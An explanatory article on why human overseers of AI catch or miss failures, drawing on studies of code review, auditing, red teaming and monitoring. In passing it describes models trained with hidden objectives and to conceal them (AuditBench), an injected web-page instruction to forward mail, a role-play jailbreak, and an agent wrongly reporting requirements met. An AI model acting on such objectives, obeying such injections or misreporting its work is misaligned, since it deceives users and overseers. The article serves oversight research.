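# Why some human overseers find AI failures and others miss them

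## What does a human overseer of AI do, and how is success measured?

A human overseer of artificial intelligence (AI) watches an AI system for failures and acts on the ones they find. Some overseers work for AI developers and examine new models before the public can use them. Others are programmers, radiologists or recruiters who are responsible for what an AI system produces at their workplace. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as deliberately monitoring a system's operation and output, and intervening when professional judgment, fixed criteria or the law calls for it. The paper judges the effectiveness of oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

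That is the right standard in the end, but it is hard to apply to a person, because a harm that never happened leaves no record of who prevented it. Studies of individual overseers mostly measure something narrower. They give a person a set of work that contains some flaws, then measure how many of the flaws the person catches and how much of the sound work the person wrongly rejects.

### Four kinds of oversight work

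An auditor investigates a model as a whole, usually before release. To audit a chat assistant, for example, the auditor talks to it in many settings, reads transcripts (records of what the model was told, said and did) and looks for unwanted tendencies, such as praising a bad business plan whenever the user sounds attached to it. At a large developer, a team does this work. One assessment by the AI company Anthropic draws on informal reports from pilot users, monitoring of internal use, a review of the training data and an automated behavioral audit.

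Red teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI system behave badly to expose its weaknesses. The target is often an agent, a system that carries out a task in several steps using tools such as a web browser. A red teamer might hide an instruction in a web page ("forward the user's mail to this address"), send the agent to that page and see whether it follows the instruction.

Reviewing finished work is the most ordinary of the four. In an experiment reported in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent wrote a function to add up a member's charges, with different rules for approved, refunded and cancelled amounts. Participants could read the code, run it on made-up inputs or question the agent before deciding whether to hand the function over.

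Monitoring happens while the system runs. In an example from Gaube and colleagues, a radiologist monitors an AI by correcting its report on a patient's scan before anyone treats the patient. AI developers also monitor their own models. Anthropic watched how its model Mythos 5.1 acted inside the company and caught rare cases of misbehavior.

People in these jobs have very different information to work from, so skill at one may not carry over to another. A reviewer has one piece of work and, with luck, a specification to check it against. An auditor has to consider everything a model might do, without a specification or a natural point at which to stop.

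### Visible failures, silent failures and hidden objectives

Dissanayake and colleagues designed their experiment around how visible a failure is. In one condition, the failure was visible: the agent's code was wrong, the automatic checks failed, and a comment named the problem. In another, the failure was silent: the code was also wrong but passed every check, and only careful reading, reasoning about the requirements or a well-aimed test could expose the defect.

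A failure can go many steps without producing an error message. *Failure as a Process* (2026), an analysis of coding agents' runs, describes an agent that was supposed to build a website in a particular folder. At step 2, its command to enter the folder failed and produced no output. The agent took the empty result for success and began building in the wrong place. By step 6 it had committed itself to the mistake, but the first error message didn't appear until step 23. Someone monitoring the run at step 10 would have seen the agent working briskly and missed the problem, unless they thought to check which folder it was in.

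A hidden objective is an aim or tendency that a model does not disclose. Most of the model's output may be perfectly good. To study this problem, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 concerning behaviors, such as excessive deference to users, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. They then trained the models further not to confess when asked. Some of the behaviors, like flattery, appear in ordinary conversation. Others may surface only in particular contexts, so an auditor who never raises geopolitics could talk to a secretly loyal model for hours without discovering its loyalty.

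### Why researchers plant failures

When failures occur naturally, researchers know only about the ones somebody found, and overseers can't tell them about the rest. In the programming experiment, participants left 43 of 71 silent defects unresolved, and in 34 of those 43 cases they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Researchers can plant failures so that they know what there was to find. Dissanayake and colleagues planted defects in code. An auditing game applies the same idea to a whole model. One team trains a model with a known flaw, and another team tries to find the flaw without being told what it is. *AuditBench* uses this setup, but its investigator is an AI agent rather than a person.

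A drawback of seeding is that planted failures may be easier to find, odder or more uniform than real ones. In *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026), an automated detector found all 50 silent failures that the researchers had planted. They had created those failures by withholding certain tools from an agent, and the detector's rules looked for runs in which the agent had not used those tools. A perfect score was therefore almost guaranteed, and the paper states that the result does not extend to silent failures in general.

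Measuring an overseer's false alarms also requires including some items without planted failures. In *AuditBench*, all 56 models have a planted failure. The investigator submits ten guesses about each model, and the run counts as a success if any of them is right. This is a reasonable way to compare auditing tools, but it cannot show how often an investigator would report a problem in a model that has none.

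### Signal detection theory

When a test includes both flawed and sound items, each judgment has one of four outcomes. Flagging a flawed item is a hit, and passing it is a miss. Flagging a sound item is a false alarm, and passing it is a correct rejection. Two rates summarize these outcomes. The hit rate H is the share of flawed items the overseer flags, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of sound items the overseer flags.

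Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, turns this pair into a measure of skill and a measure of caution. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed using it for the oversight of AI. The theory assumes that every item gives the overseer some impression of wrongness. Flawed items give stronger impressions on average than sound ones, but the strength varies within each group, so the bell curves for the two groups overlap. The overseer sets a threshold and flags any item whose impression is stronger.

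Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two curves. The criterion, c, is the position of the line:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.10) is about −1.28. A d′ of zero means the overseer can't tell flawed work from sound work. A c of zero puts the line midway between the curves. A positive c means the person wants more evidence before calling something a failure, while a negative c means they are quick to suspect one. For convenience, the formulas assume two normal curves of equal width, which may not hold in practice.

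### A worked case: the EduPanel study

A study in *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) provides both rates. EduPanel is an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy, visual design and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience, recruited from universities in Taiwan, rated 12 videos on ten of these qualities. They first scored every video without seeing the AI's assessment. In a second round, they saw the AI's score and reasons, rated their agreement on a five-point scale, and could revise their own score.

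The researchers had altered 34 of the 120 AI scores by at least two points each, with no more than three altered scores in any one video. They warned participants that "the assistant can be wrong" but didn't tell them that errors had been planted. They later discarded 8 altered scores as invalid tests, which left 26 planted errors, of which 9 were too favorable to the video and 17 were too harsh. For comparison, they used 80 unaltered scores within one point of a reference score. An agreement rating of 1 or 2 counted as catching an error.

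By that rule, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the sound scores. Since z(0.44) is about −0.15 and z(0.10) is about −1.28, d′ is about 1.13 and c is about 0.72. The experts could distinguish sound AI scores from wrong ones to some degree, but they often confused the two and tended to accept the scores they saw.

The value of c depends partly on the scoring rule. If the researchers had also counted a middling rating of 3 as a catch, hits and false alarms would both have risen and c would have fallen. The estimate of sensitivity depends less on that rule. Using the whole agreement scale, Dong and colleagues found that a planted error got a lower rating than a sound score 77% of the time, close to the figure of about 79% predicted by two normal curves 1.13 standard deviations apart.

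However, a person's sensitivity varies with the difficulty of the material. The experts caught 29% of the errors that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four. At the same false-alarm rate, their d′ was about 0.73 for the smaller errors and about 1.41 for the larger ones. A comparison between two overseers is fair only if both review the same material or material of equal difficulty.

The 44% figure may be generous, because the researchers kept only errors that a viewer could verify from the video itself and dropped cases where the experts had no clear consensus. Errors in real use are not screened this way. One biology video placed DNA replication in the wrong phase of the cell cycle. The AI flagged the error, but all 12 experts missed it in their first round, and one remarked that they lacked the knowledge to judge. However, the reference scores came from a single researcher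 who had read the AI's comments, and the experts' unaided scores agreed only moderately with one another, so some of the "false alarms" may have been defensible opinions. The study is direct evidence about people checking AI output, but that output was a set of ratings, which is very different from the transcript of an agent at work.

### What happens when flaws are rare

About a quarter of the scores in that comparison were planted errors, and at that rate nearly 60% of the experts' alarms were real. Most AI systems in use fail less often. If a reviewer with the same hit and false-alarm rates checked 1,000 items, 2% of them flawed, the reviewer would catch about 9 of the 20 flawed items and wrongly flag 98 of the 980 sound ones, so only about 8% of the alarms would be real.

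The reviewer has not changed, though in practice reviewers may also pay less attention when failures are rare, which would lower the hit rate itself. Accuracy doesn't help here either, because a colleague who approves everything without looking is right 98% of the time, compared with about 89% for this reviewer.

An employer who sees a 44% catch rate may want reviewers to be more suspicious. The table compares the *EduPanel* figures with those of two hypothetical reviewers.

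| Reviewer | Flaws caught | Sound items flagged | d′ | c | Real alarms when 2% of items are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts in *EduPanel* | 44% | 10% | 1.13 | 0.72 | 8% |
| Equally skilled, more suspicious | 71% | 29% | 1.13 | 0 | 5% |
| More skilled | 76% | 10% | 2.00 | 0.28 | 13% |

The two imaginary reviewers look about equal if we count only the flaws they catch, but the suspicious one flags work on weaker evidence and so raises nearly three times as many false alarms. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) makes a similar distinction for AI models that act as overseers. A model's accuracy as a judge can change because it has become better at telling flawed work from sound work or because it has become quicker to flag work as flawed, and the two call for opposite remedies.

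There is some evidence that skill and suspicion can vary independently in people too. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 participants judged whether a given theme ran through a set of 16 words, some of them with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Seeing a recommendation made people readier to say the theme was present, but their sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell when it was present and when it wasn't, did not differ significantly from that of people without AI help. Participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their knowledge did not predict how readily they said the theme was present. These were lay people solving word puzzles, so the result is only weak evidence about people who review an agent's code.

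Moving the line can still be the right thing to do. If p is the share of flawed items, the theory puts the cheapest criterion at

c = ln[(1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)] ÷ d′

How suspicious an overseer should be depends on how much harm a miss does compared with a false alarm, and on how accurate the AI is. If 2% of outputs are flawed, the *EduPanel* experts' criterion of 0.72 would be ideal if a miss did about 22 times as much harm as a false alarm, and a neutral criterion would be ideal at 49 times. A ratio of 22 is too high for a typo in a meeting summary, while 49 may be too low for an agent with access to a hospital's records. In the model in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a person who is about as accurate as the AI does best with no leaning toward accepting or rejecting its advice, and a person who is less accurate than the AI does better by accepting more of it.

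### What the law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires competent human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which can include software for ranking job applicants or assessing creditworthiness. *Article 14* requires providers to build these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, detect anomalies, interpret and override the output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. *Article 26* requires deployers, the organizations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them. For remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face from camera footage, Article 14 requires at least two such people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control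 and asylum.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include employment and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. Systems already on the market before those dates must comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

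Neither article specifies how competent an overseer must be or how to test it. In practice, according to a piece from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, companies point to an organizational chart and assume that is enough. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets a more demanding standard, under which an effective overseer needs the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control and the right intentions. A test with seeded failures mainly measures knowledge, so an overseer could have a superb d′ and still be ineffective for lack of authority to stop the system.

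In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum describe regulators as choosing between checklists, which are simple but may not work, and experiments with real overseers in each setting, which are expensive and slow. The *EduPanel* study gives an idea of the effort such experiments take. Twelve experts watched 12 videos and judged them twice, which produced 26 usable planted errors.

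## At which step do overseers miss a failure?

A catch rate shows how many failures a person missed, but not why. Someone who missed a flaw because they never ran a test that could expose it needs help deciding what to check, while someone who ran the test but misread the result needs help interpreting what they see.

Dissanayake and colleagues recorded enough of each participant's work in their programming experiment to tell such cases apart. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each completed six short tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct function, one with a visible failure and one with a silent failure, in an order that varied between participants. Participants could submit a function only after it passed some automatic checks. They were warned that these checks covered only basic functionality and did not guarantee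 that the code met every requirement. After the first round, participants saw how their three solutions had done.

### Following 71 silent failures to the end

The experiment produced 71 usable cases of silent failure. To work out how far each one got, the researchers reviewed the participant's test runs, edits and messages to the agent. Where the log was unclear, they also watched video from the participant's smart glasses.

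| Step | Cases that reached it | Share of the previous step | Misses among cases that went no further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received code with a silent failure | 71 | | 6 relied on the automatic checks alone |
| Did some extra checking | 65 | 92% | 23 involved only generic checks |
| Checked a risk relevant to the task | 40 | 62% | 5 concerned the wrong risk |
| Produced evidence that exposed the flaw | 35 | 88% | 5 participants did not see what it meant |
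| Recognized the flaw | 30 | 86% | 4 participants did not manage to fix it |
| Fixed the flaw | 26 | 87% | |

Participants fixed two more flaws outside this sequence, for a total of 28. According to the paper's text, they fixed both by reading and editing the code, but a figure caption attributes one of the fixes to a generic check.

Of the 43 misses, 34 occurred before the participant had produced any evidence of the flaw. Only six of these came from participants who relied on the automatic checks alone. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more, such as rerunning an example, questioning the agent or reading the code. The largest group of misses, 23, came from participants whose extra checking was all generic. In another five, the participant investigated a sensible risk that was not the real one.

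These figures depend on how the researchers interpreted what people did. One author classified all the messages and tests. A second independently classified about a quarter of them and agreed 75% of the time. The logs also show little of what participants read or thought, so someone who studied the right line of code but misunderstood it could be counted as having checked nothing specific.

### Generic checks and diagnostic tests

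In the billing task, the function that added up a member's charges had to subtract refunds and leave out cancelled charges. The agent's code left out refunds as well, instead of subtracting them. For a member with an approved $50 charge and a $50 refund, correct code returns $0, while the agent's code returns $50. A participant who tried the function on this member would be running a diagnostic test, meaning one whose result depends on whether the suspected failure is present.

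If the participant instead tries an approved charge of $50 and a cancelled charge of $30, the flawed code and the correct code both return $50. The test covers a real requirement, and running it may well feel like careful work, but it can't reveal the flaw. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own solution might reveal a problem, but neither is based on an idea of what could be wrong.

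The hard part is thinking of refunds as something the agent may have mishandled. In a task about merging duplicate tags, one participant noticed that the supplied example didn't test whether the code ignored capital letters. The participant tested this and the code failed. Another ran the available tests and, when they all passed, "assumed the solution was correct". Some participants asked the agent to write tests for them. That can work, but the person still has to know what the tests cover and leave out.

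Some tests seem much harder to think of than others. Participants fixed the billing flaw in 9 of 12 cases, but in a task about merging overlapping class times, they fixed the flaw in only 1 of 12. The agent's code for that task used "less than or equal to" where it needed "less than", so it merged a class ending at 10:00 with another starting at 10:00. Some of the gap may arise because refunds are an obvious part of billing, whereas a reviewer has to think of back-to-back classes unprompted. Because success varied so much between tasks, the overall rate of 39% depends as much on which six defects the researchers chose as on the programmers.

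### Failures nobody asked about

The brief for the billing task at least mentioned refunds. Security flaws are harder to catch, because a program can do everything its description requires and still be unsafe. In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional developers about security, then watched 14 of them work with an AI coding assistant. Each developer chose a task with a security risk that the instructions did not mention. In one task, a program saved every uploaded file to the same temporary location, so two people uploading at once could receive each other's files.

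None of the 14 developers mentioned security in their first request to the AI, although they had just discussed it in an interview. Only two caught a security problem that the task had not pointed out. One was reading a function for updating user profiles and saw that it took the user's identity from the request, so anyone could change someone else's profile by sending that person's ID. The other finished a repair and asked the AI whether any security concerns remained. The AI raised denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a system with requests and which the developer had not thought of.

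The second catch shows that a broad question to the AI can be useful. The question was more specific than "check the code" because it named a type of failure, but the developer didn't need to know the answer in advance.

The study measured what developers notice when no one asks them to look for security flaws. They might have found far more if asked, and one participant said he would not have been satisfied with the same result in his job. The developers also chose among three tasks, so they did not all face the same flaws. The study found no clear link between years of experience and success, but two successes are too few to rule one out.

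### Doing the AI's work again

An overseer with a large amount of material also has to decide what to leave unchecked. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave this problem to 12 people with experience of grading student work in psychology or computer science. In four workshops, the participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer.

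Most participants started by grading every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. They knew their job was to oversee the AI, but the material looked like an ordinary stack of exams. One participant said they had "reverted to old habits". Many found the work frustrating, and all four groups concluded they could not check everything this way.

Afterwards, they suggested concentrating on answers with zero or full marks, unusual answers that the AI might have misunderstood, and borderline cases where a grading error could make a student fail. In their designs for a better grading tool, two groups left out "accept" and "reject" buttons for individual answers because these would encourage people to judge every answer.

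Faas and colleagues did not count how many grading errors the participants caught, so the workshops can't show that checking only a subset of answers would have worked better. Regrading is a good way to find errors when there is time for it. But at 15 seconds per answer, it spreads an overseer's attention evenly over easy and risky cases, so the overseer may already be likely to miss an error before reading the answer that contains it.

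### Judging evidence that is already in view

Overseers also miss failures when they have only one small thing to check. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Python programmers whether AI-written assertions were correct. An assertion is a line of code that specifies what must be true of a function's output. Each programmer saw ten functions, each with a description and one assertion, and could assume the functions were correct, so any error had to be in the assertion.

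Participants recognized 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. If incorrect assertions count as the flawed items, d′ is only about 0.6. Participants' confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both kinds of assertion.

In the paper's opening example, a function checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than some threshold. The AI's assertion compares each number only with numbers of a different value. It should compare each number with those in other positions, because two equal numbers are as close as numbers can be. For a list containing 2 twice, the function correctly returns true, but the assertion reports an error.

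That mistake is hard to see because the assertion reads like the description. When ten programmers talked through their reasoning in a follow-up study, many of them compared the assertion with the documentation piece by piece. This can reveal a missing requirement, but it is a poor way to catch a line that matches the wording and gets the logic wrong. Even a programmer looking at the flawed line may need to think of a test input, such as 2 and 2, and work out what happens to be sure the line is wrong.

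The AI's explanations did not help participants overall. When the explanations were poor, participants judged assertions less accurately than with accurate explanations, and were more confident than with no explanation (4.25 against 3.99 out of 5). The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are several generations old, so the exact percentages may not apply to current models' errors.

### How radiologists miss what they look at

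Radiologists have studied this problem for longer. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019) describes a classic experiment in which Kundel, Nodine and Carmody tracked the eyes of clinicians searching chest X-rays for lung nodules, small growths that can be a sign of cancer. The experimenters sorted the missed nodules into three groups. In a search error, the clinician never looked at the nodule. In a recognition error, the clinician looked at it only briefly. In a decision error, the clinician looked at it for a long time or came back to it, but still did not report it.

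About 30% of the misses were search errors, 25% were recognition errors and 45% were decision errors, so the clinicians had looked at roughly 70% of the nodules they missed. According to *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*, the researchers counted a look shorter than 600 milliseconds as a failure to recognize the nodule and a longer one as a wrong decision about it.

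The review *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* points out that some abnormalities take longer to recognize than others, so a single cut-off may put errors in the wrong group. The proportions of search, recognition and decision errors also change with the type of image. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* describes a study of a virtual flight through the colon, in which viewers made almost no search errors and most of their misses were failures to recognize what passed in front of them. In three-dimensional chest scans, decision errors made up a relatively small share.

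The clinicians reading X-rays usually had the evidence in front of them, while in about four-fifths of the misses in the coding experiment, the programmer never produced any. But the tasks also differed. A nodule is already on the film, so the clinician only has to look at it and judge it correctly. To get proof that a billing function ignores refunds, somebody has to run the right input or work through the code in their head.

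Participants could view the flawed code throughout, and some may have looked straight at it. The gaze measures that Dissanayake and colleagues report, such as how many times per minute the eyes came to rest, do not show whether they did. Some of the misses in the early steps could be recognition errors of the kind that Kundel's group described.

What a person is looking for also affects what they recognize. In another experiment described by Wu and Wolfe, 24 radiologists searched chest scans for nodules, and the researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla into the last scan. Twenty radiologists did not notice it, although their eyes rested on it for about a third of a second on average. This is an extreme case, because a gorilla would never appear in a real scan, and it comes from medical imaging rather than AI oversight. But it suggests that an overseer who reads a transcript for one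 kind of failure could look directly at another and miss it.

The right remedy depends on the type of miss. Kundel and colleagues found that radiologists did better after seeing which spots they had looked at for a long time without reporting anything. This feedback lets people reconsider a spot they have already looked at, but it can't help with one they never looked at. Looking everywhere isn't a sensible aim either, since expert radiologists tend to look at less of an image than novices do. In one study of three-dimensional lung scans, radiologists searched about 26% of the lung tissue on average, but that portion contained 75% of the nodules.

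### A reasonable process with a wrong result

An agent that browses the web can produce dozens of steps and screenshots, so overseers often rely on a rough idea of what it did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check one such agent, Magentic-UI, each with 12 technology workers.

In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The agent gave a wrong answer in 10 of 12 completed attempts. In six attempts, it couldn't find the youth price and used an estimate. Three participants noticed this, but none found the correct answer. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

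In the second study, participants judged finished answers using different summaries. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". A logical plan can still produce a wrong answer if the agent gets one step wrong, for instance by picking the wrong date or missing part of a page.

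Participants recognized wrong answers as wrong 39% of the time when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% of the time when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The list may direct people toward what could be wrong, but each format was used with different tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the difference.

For the third study, the researchers built a new interface around the list of requirements and assumptions, with links from each item to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the original one. Half of the answers were wrong.

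| | Original interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when participants caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when participants missed an error (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Accuracy differed by two judgments out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the small improvement came entirely from rejecting fewer sound answers. Participants found errors faster but did not find more of them, and they became more confident in the answers they should have rejected. With 12 participants, these estimates are very uncertain, and the data are also compatible with no effect on speed.

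The green check mark beside each requirement the agent had supposedly met may be one reason for the extra confidence. The researchers wrote these checklists by hand but based them on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported meeting still got a check mark. The mark could look like independent confirmation when it only repeated the agent's claim. Participants also tended to check things with a clear answer, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere.

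Developers describe similar habits in their everyday work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 regular users of software agents, 12 of whom worked at the authors' own company. The developers rarely watched an agent while it was running. They mostly reviewed its work afterwards, and many used one or more of four shortcuts:

- They read the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it.
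- They treated passed tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the output, the agent's reasons or a summary of the changes for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject themselves.

Each shortcut saves a lot of reading but can miss a particular kind of failure. An overseer who reads only the plan won't see that the agent departed from it. Tests can pass if they leave out the case that breaks the code, which is how the silent failures in the programming experiment went undetected. Skimming works best on failures that look wrong, so it can miss errors in output that looks plausible.

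The fourth shortcut is the most worrying because it leads people to check least effectively where they know least. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit". Another developer, working on code that other teams depended on, also read every line but insisted on knowing exactly what each one did. Both would look thorough in a record of which files they opened.

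Dhanorkar and colleagues relied on developers' accounts of their own work and did not measure how many failures the developers missed by taking these shortcuts. Many of the developers gave their agents small tasks, for which a quick look may be enough. The same shortcuts could be riskier with agents that work alone for hours.

### Confidence, thoroughness and time

People's confidence is a poor guide to whether they have missed a failure. In the first round of the programming experiment, participants' average confidence was 4.30 out of 5 when they had fixed the silent failure and 4.12 when they had not. In the second round, the figures were 4.22 and 3.94. Participants learned after the first round that some of their solutions had failed, but their confidence did not become a significantly better guide.

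Ratings of thoroughness were more useful, but only for comparing one person's checks with each other. Sixteen participants fixed one of their two silent failures and missed the other. On a five-point scale, they rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough for the one they fixed. An overseer who says "I checked this one less than usual" may therefore be giving a useful warning. The ratings did not reliably show which of two people had checked more carefully, because people use the scale differently.

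Even an overseer's sincere account of what they checked may be unreliable. In a laboratory study that Wu and Wolfe describe, people viewed a scene for three seconds and then marked where they thought they had looked. They were no more accurate than when they guessed where someone else would have looked. Remembering eye movements is very different from remembering which tests one ran, but overseers who have scrolled through a long transcript may have a similarly poor idea of what they read.

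Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent failure and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time probably came after they found the flaw, because they then had to fix the code and test it again. The difference therefore doesn't show that five more minutes would have turned the misses into catches.

When participants fixed the flaw, they also spent 62% of their time on the task not typing, compared with 43% when they missed it. They may have been reading or thinking during those pauses. Neither general eye movements nor heart and breathing measurements reliably showed whether a participant had caught the flaw.

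### Why some attempts went better than others

Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent failures in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. They did extra checking about equally often in both rounds (92% and 91% of cases), but their checks exposed the flaw more often in the second, in 57% of cases compared with 42%. They were also more likely to recognize the flaw once they had exposed it, doing so in 11 of 15 cases in the first round and 19 of 20 in the second.

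After the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, the improvements in recognizing and fixing flaws remained statistically significant, but the improvements in choosing relevant checks and producing evidence did not. The progress may come from practice or from the feedback between rounds. One participant said that failing a task they had thought was fine made them suspect "a trap in the questions". Everyone received the feedback, so the experiment can't separate the two. The difference matters because overseers outside a laboratory often don't learn what they missed.

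A visible failure may also make people more careful for a short time. In interviews before the experiment, one AI user said they didn't look at much of what an agent did "unless it is not working". In the experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent failures that came directly after a visible one. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. The second figure comes from six people, so the effect might not appear in a larger study. Overall, participants fixed about 40% of silent failures, whether these came before or after the visible failure in the same round.

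Radiologists who have found one abnormality become less likely to report a second in the same image. In many of these misses, the radiologist did look at the second abnormality. Later research suggests that the misses do not happen because radiologists feel satisfied and stop searching, as was first thought. A programmer who finds one bug in an agent's code might overlook the next in the same way. The experiment with the coding agent could not test this, because each function had at most one planted defect.

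Knowledge of the subject seemed to help. Self-rated beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent failures, compared with 39% for intermediate and 57% for advanced programmers. Only six people were beginners and seven were advanced, and nobody had more than two silent failures to find, so these figures can't show whether a particular person would do well again. The tasks were also short and the stakes low, and one participant said they would have checked more carefully if a mistake had mattered.

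Experience with AI agents had no detectable link with catching failures. People who often gave AI systems multi-step work were no more thorough than those who rarely did, and they caught no more of the silent failures.

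## How much do overseers differ, and is the difference skill or luck?

In the programming experiment, some participants fixed both of their silent failures and others fixed neither. Those who fixed both may be better at oversight, but they may also have had easier tasks or tasks on familiar subjects, or happened to think of the right test. An employer choosing someone to review an agent's next piece of work needs to know which explanation is right, because luck won't carry over to that work and knowledge of one subject may not help with another.

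### Red teamers with hundreds of attempts

Luck matters less when a person makes many attempts. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early red-teaming exercise at Anthropic in which 324 paid crowdworkers in the United States made 38,961 attempts, or attacks, to get an AI assistant to say harmful things. Each attack was a conversation on one topic, usually one to four turns long. At every turn the assistant offered two replies and the worker picked the more harmful one. A second AI model, trained on choices like these, scored how harmless each reply was. The researchers measured an attack's success by the lowest score in the conversation.

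Some versions of the assistant were harder to provoke than others, so the researchers assigned workers to versions at random. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much more or less effective than average each worker was, adjusting for the assistant's size and safety training, how harmful the worker's stated plan was, and the website the worker came from. They concluded that some workers were particularly effective and others were not.

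About 50 people made roughly 80% of the attacks, an average of some 600 each. Luck is unlikely to explain a large gap between two people with that many attempts. The other 270 or so averaged fewer than 30 attacks each, so their individual estimates are much rougher.

But a lasting gap in scores can come from something other than ability. Most workers earned a fixed amount for every five conversations, which rewarded speed. Some reused a template that asked for an insulting word starting with a given letter, for one group after another. A hundred attacks from one template may all expose the same weakness, and the estimates don't measure how many different weaknesses a person found.

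The estimates also depend on which attacks people chose to try. Someone skilled at getting a model to write malicious software would have looked ordinary if they spent the session asking for insults. The models had learned some Python, but the researchers saw no attacks involving code, and they thought a group with more domain experts might have tried some.

Workers also rated their own success, but those ratings are a weaker basis for comparing people, because a worker with a high success rate could have rated their attacks generously. Three reviewers re-rated 1,000 of the attacks. Even after the ratings were simplified to success or failure, the reviewers' agreement with one another and with the original worker was only 0.49, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

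This is direct evidence about people who test AI, but it dates from 2022. The researchers could get around one assistant's safety training by asking it to play a malevolent character, so the people who did best then might not do best against a current model. The testers were also trying to provoke bad behavior, which is different from noticing a flaw in work that looks fine.

Newer studies can have much less data on each red teamer. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 people who belong to stereotyped groups tried to get language models to behave harmfully in sessions of about 45 minutes. They made 82 attempts, or about four each, of which 52 succeeded, 14 were ambiguous and 16 failed.

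Suppose all 20 overseers were equally skilled, each made exactly four attempts, and each attempt had a 63% chance of success. About three of them would succeed every time, and about three would succeed at most once. A ranking would put the first group at the top and the second at the bottom, though only luck separated them. The real attempts also varied in length, from one turn to 26.

### Reviewers who find different problems

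Usability testing offers more evidence about how reviewers differ, although it isn't AI oversight. An evaluator watches people use a product and lists the problems they run into. Like an auditor, the evaluator has no complete list of the problems that exist.

Jacobsen, Hertzum and John (1998), in *The Evaluator Effect in Usability Tests*, gave four evaluators the same four videotaped sessions. Of the 93 problems the evaluators reported, only 20% were found by all four, and 46% were found by just one. They overlapped more on severe problems, of which 41% were found by all four and 22% by just one.

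People who evaluate the same system often find different problems, which researchers call the evaluator effect. In *The evaluator effect* (2003), Hertzum and Jacobsen reviewed eleven studies and found it among both novices and experienced evaluators. For each pair of evaluators, they measured agreement as the number of problems both found divided by the number at least one found. Average agreement ranged from 5% to 65% across the studies.

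Two equally good evaluators can disagree a lot, so low agreement doesn't necessarily mean a large difference in skill. Suppose each has a 43% chance of noticing any given problem, independently of the other. Both will notice about 18% of the problems and at least one will notice about 68%, so their agreement, the share of noticed problems that both noticed, will be only 27%. Sauro's *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?* collected 33 agreement figures from other studies, and their median was also 27%.

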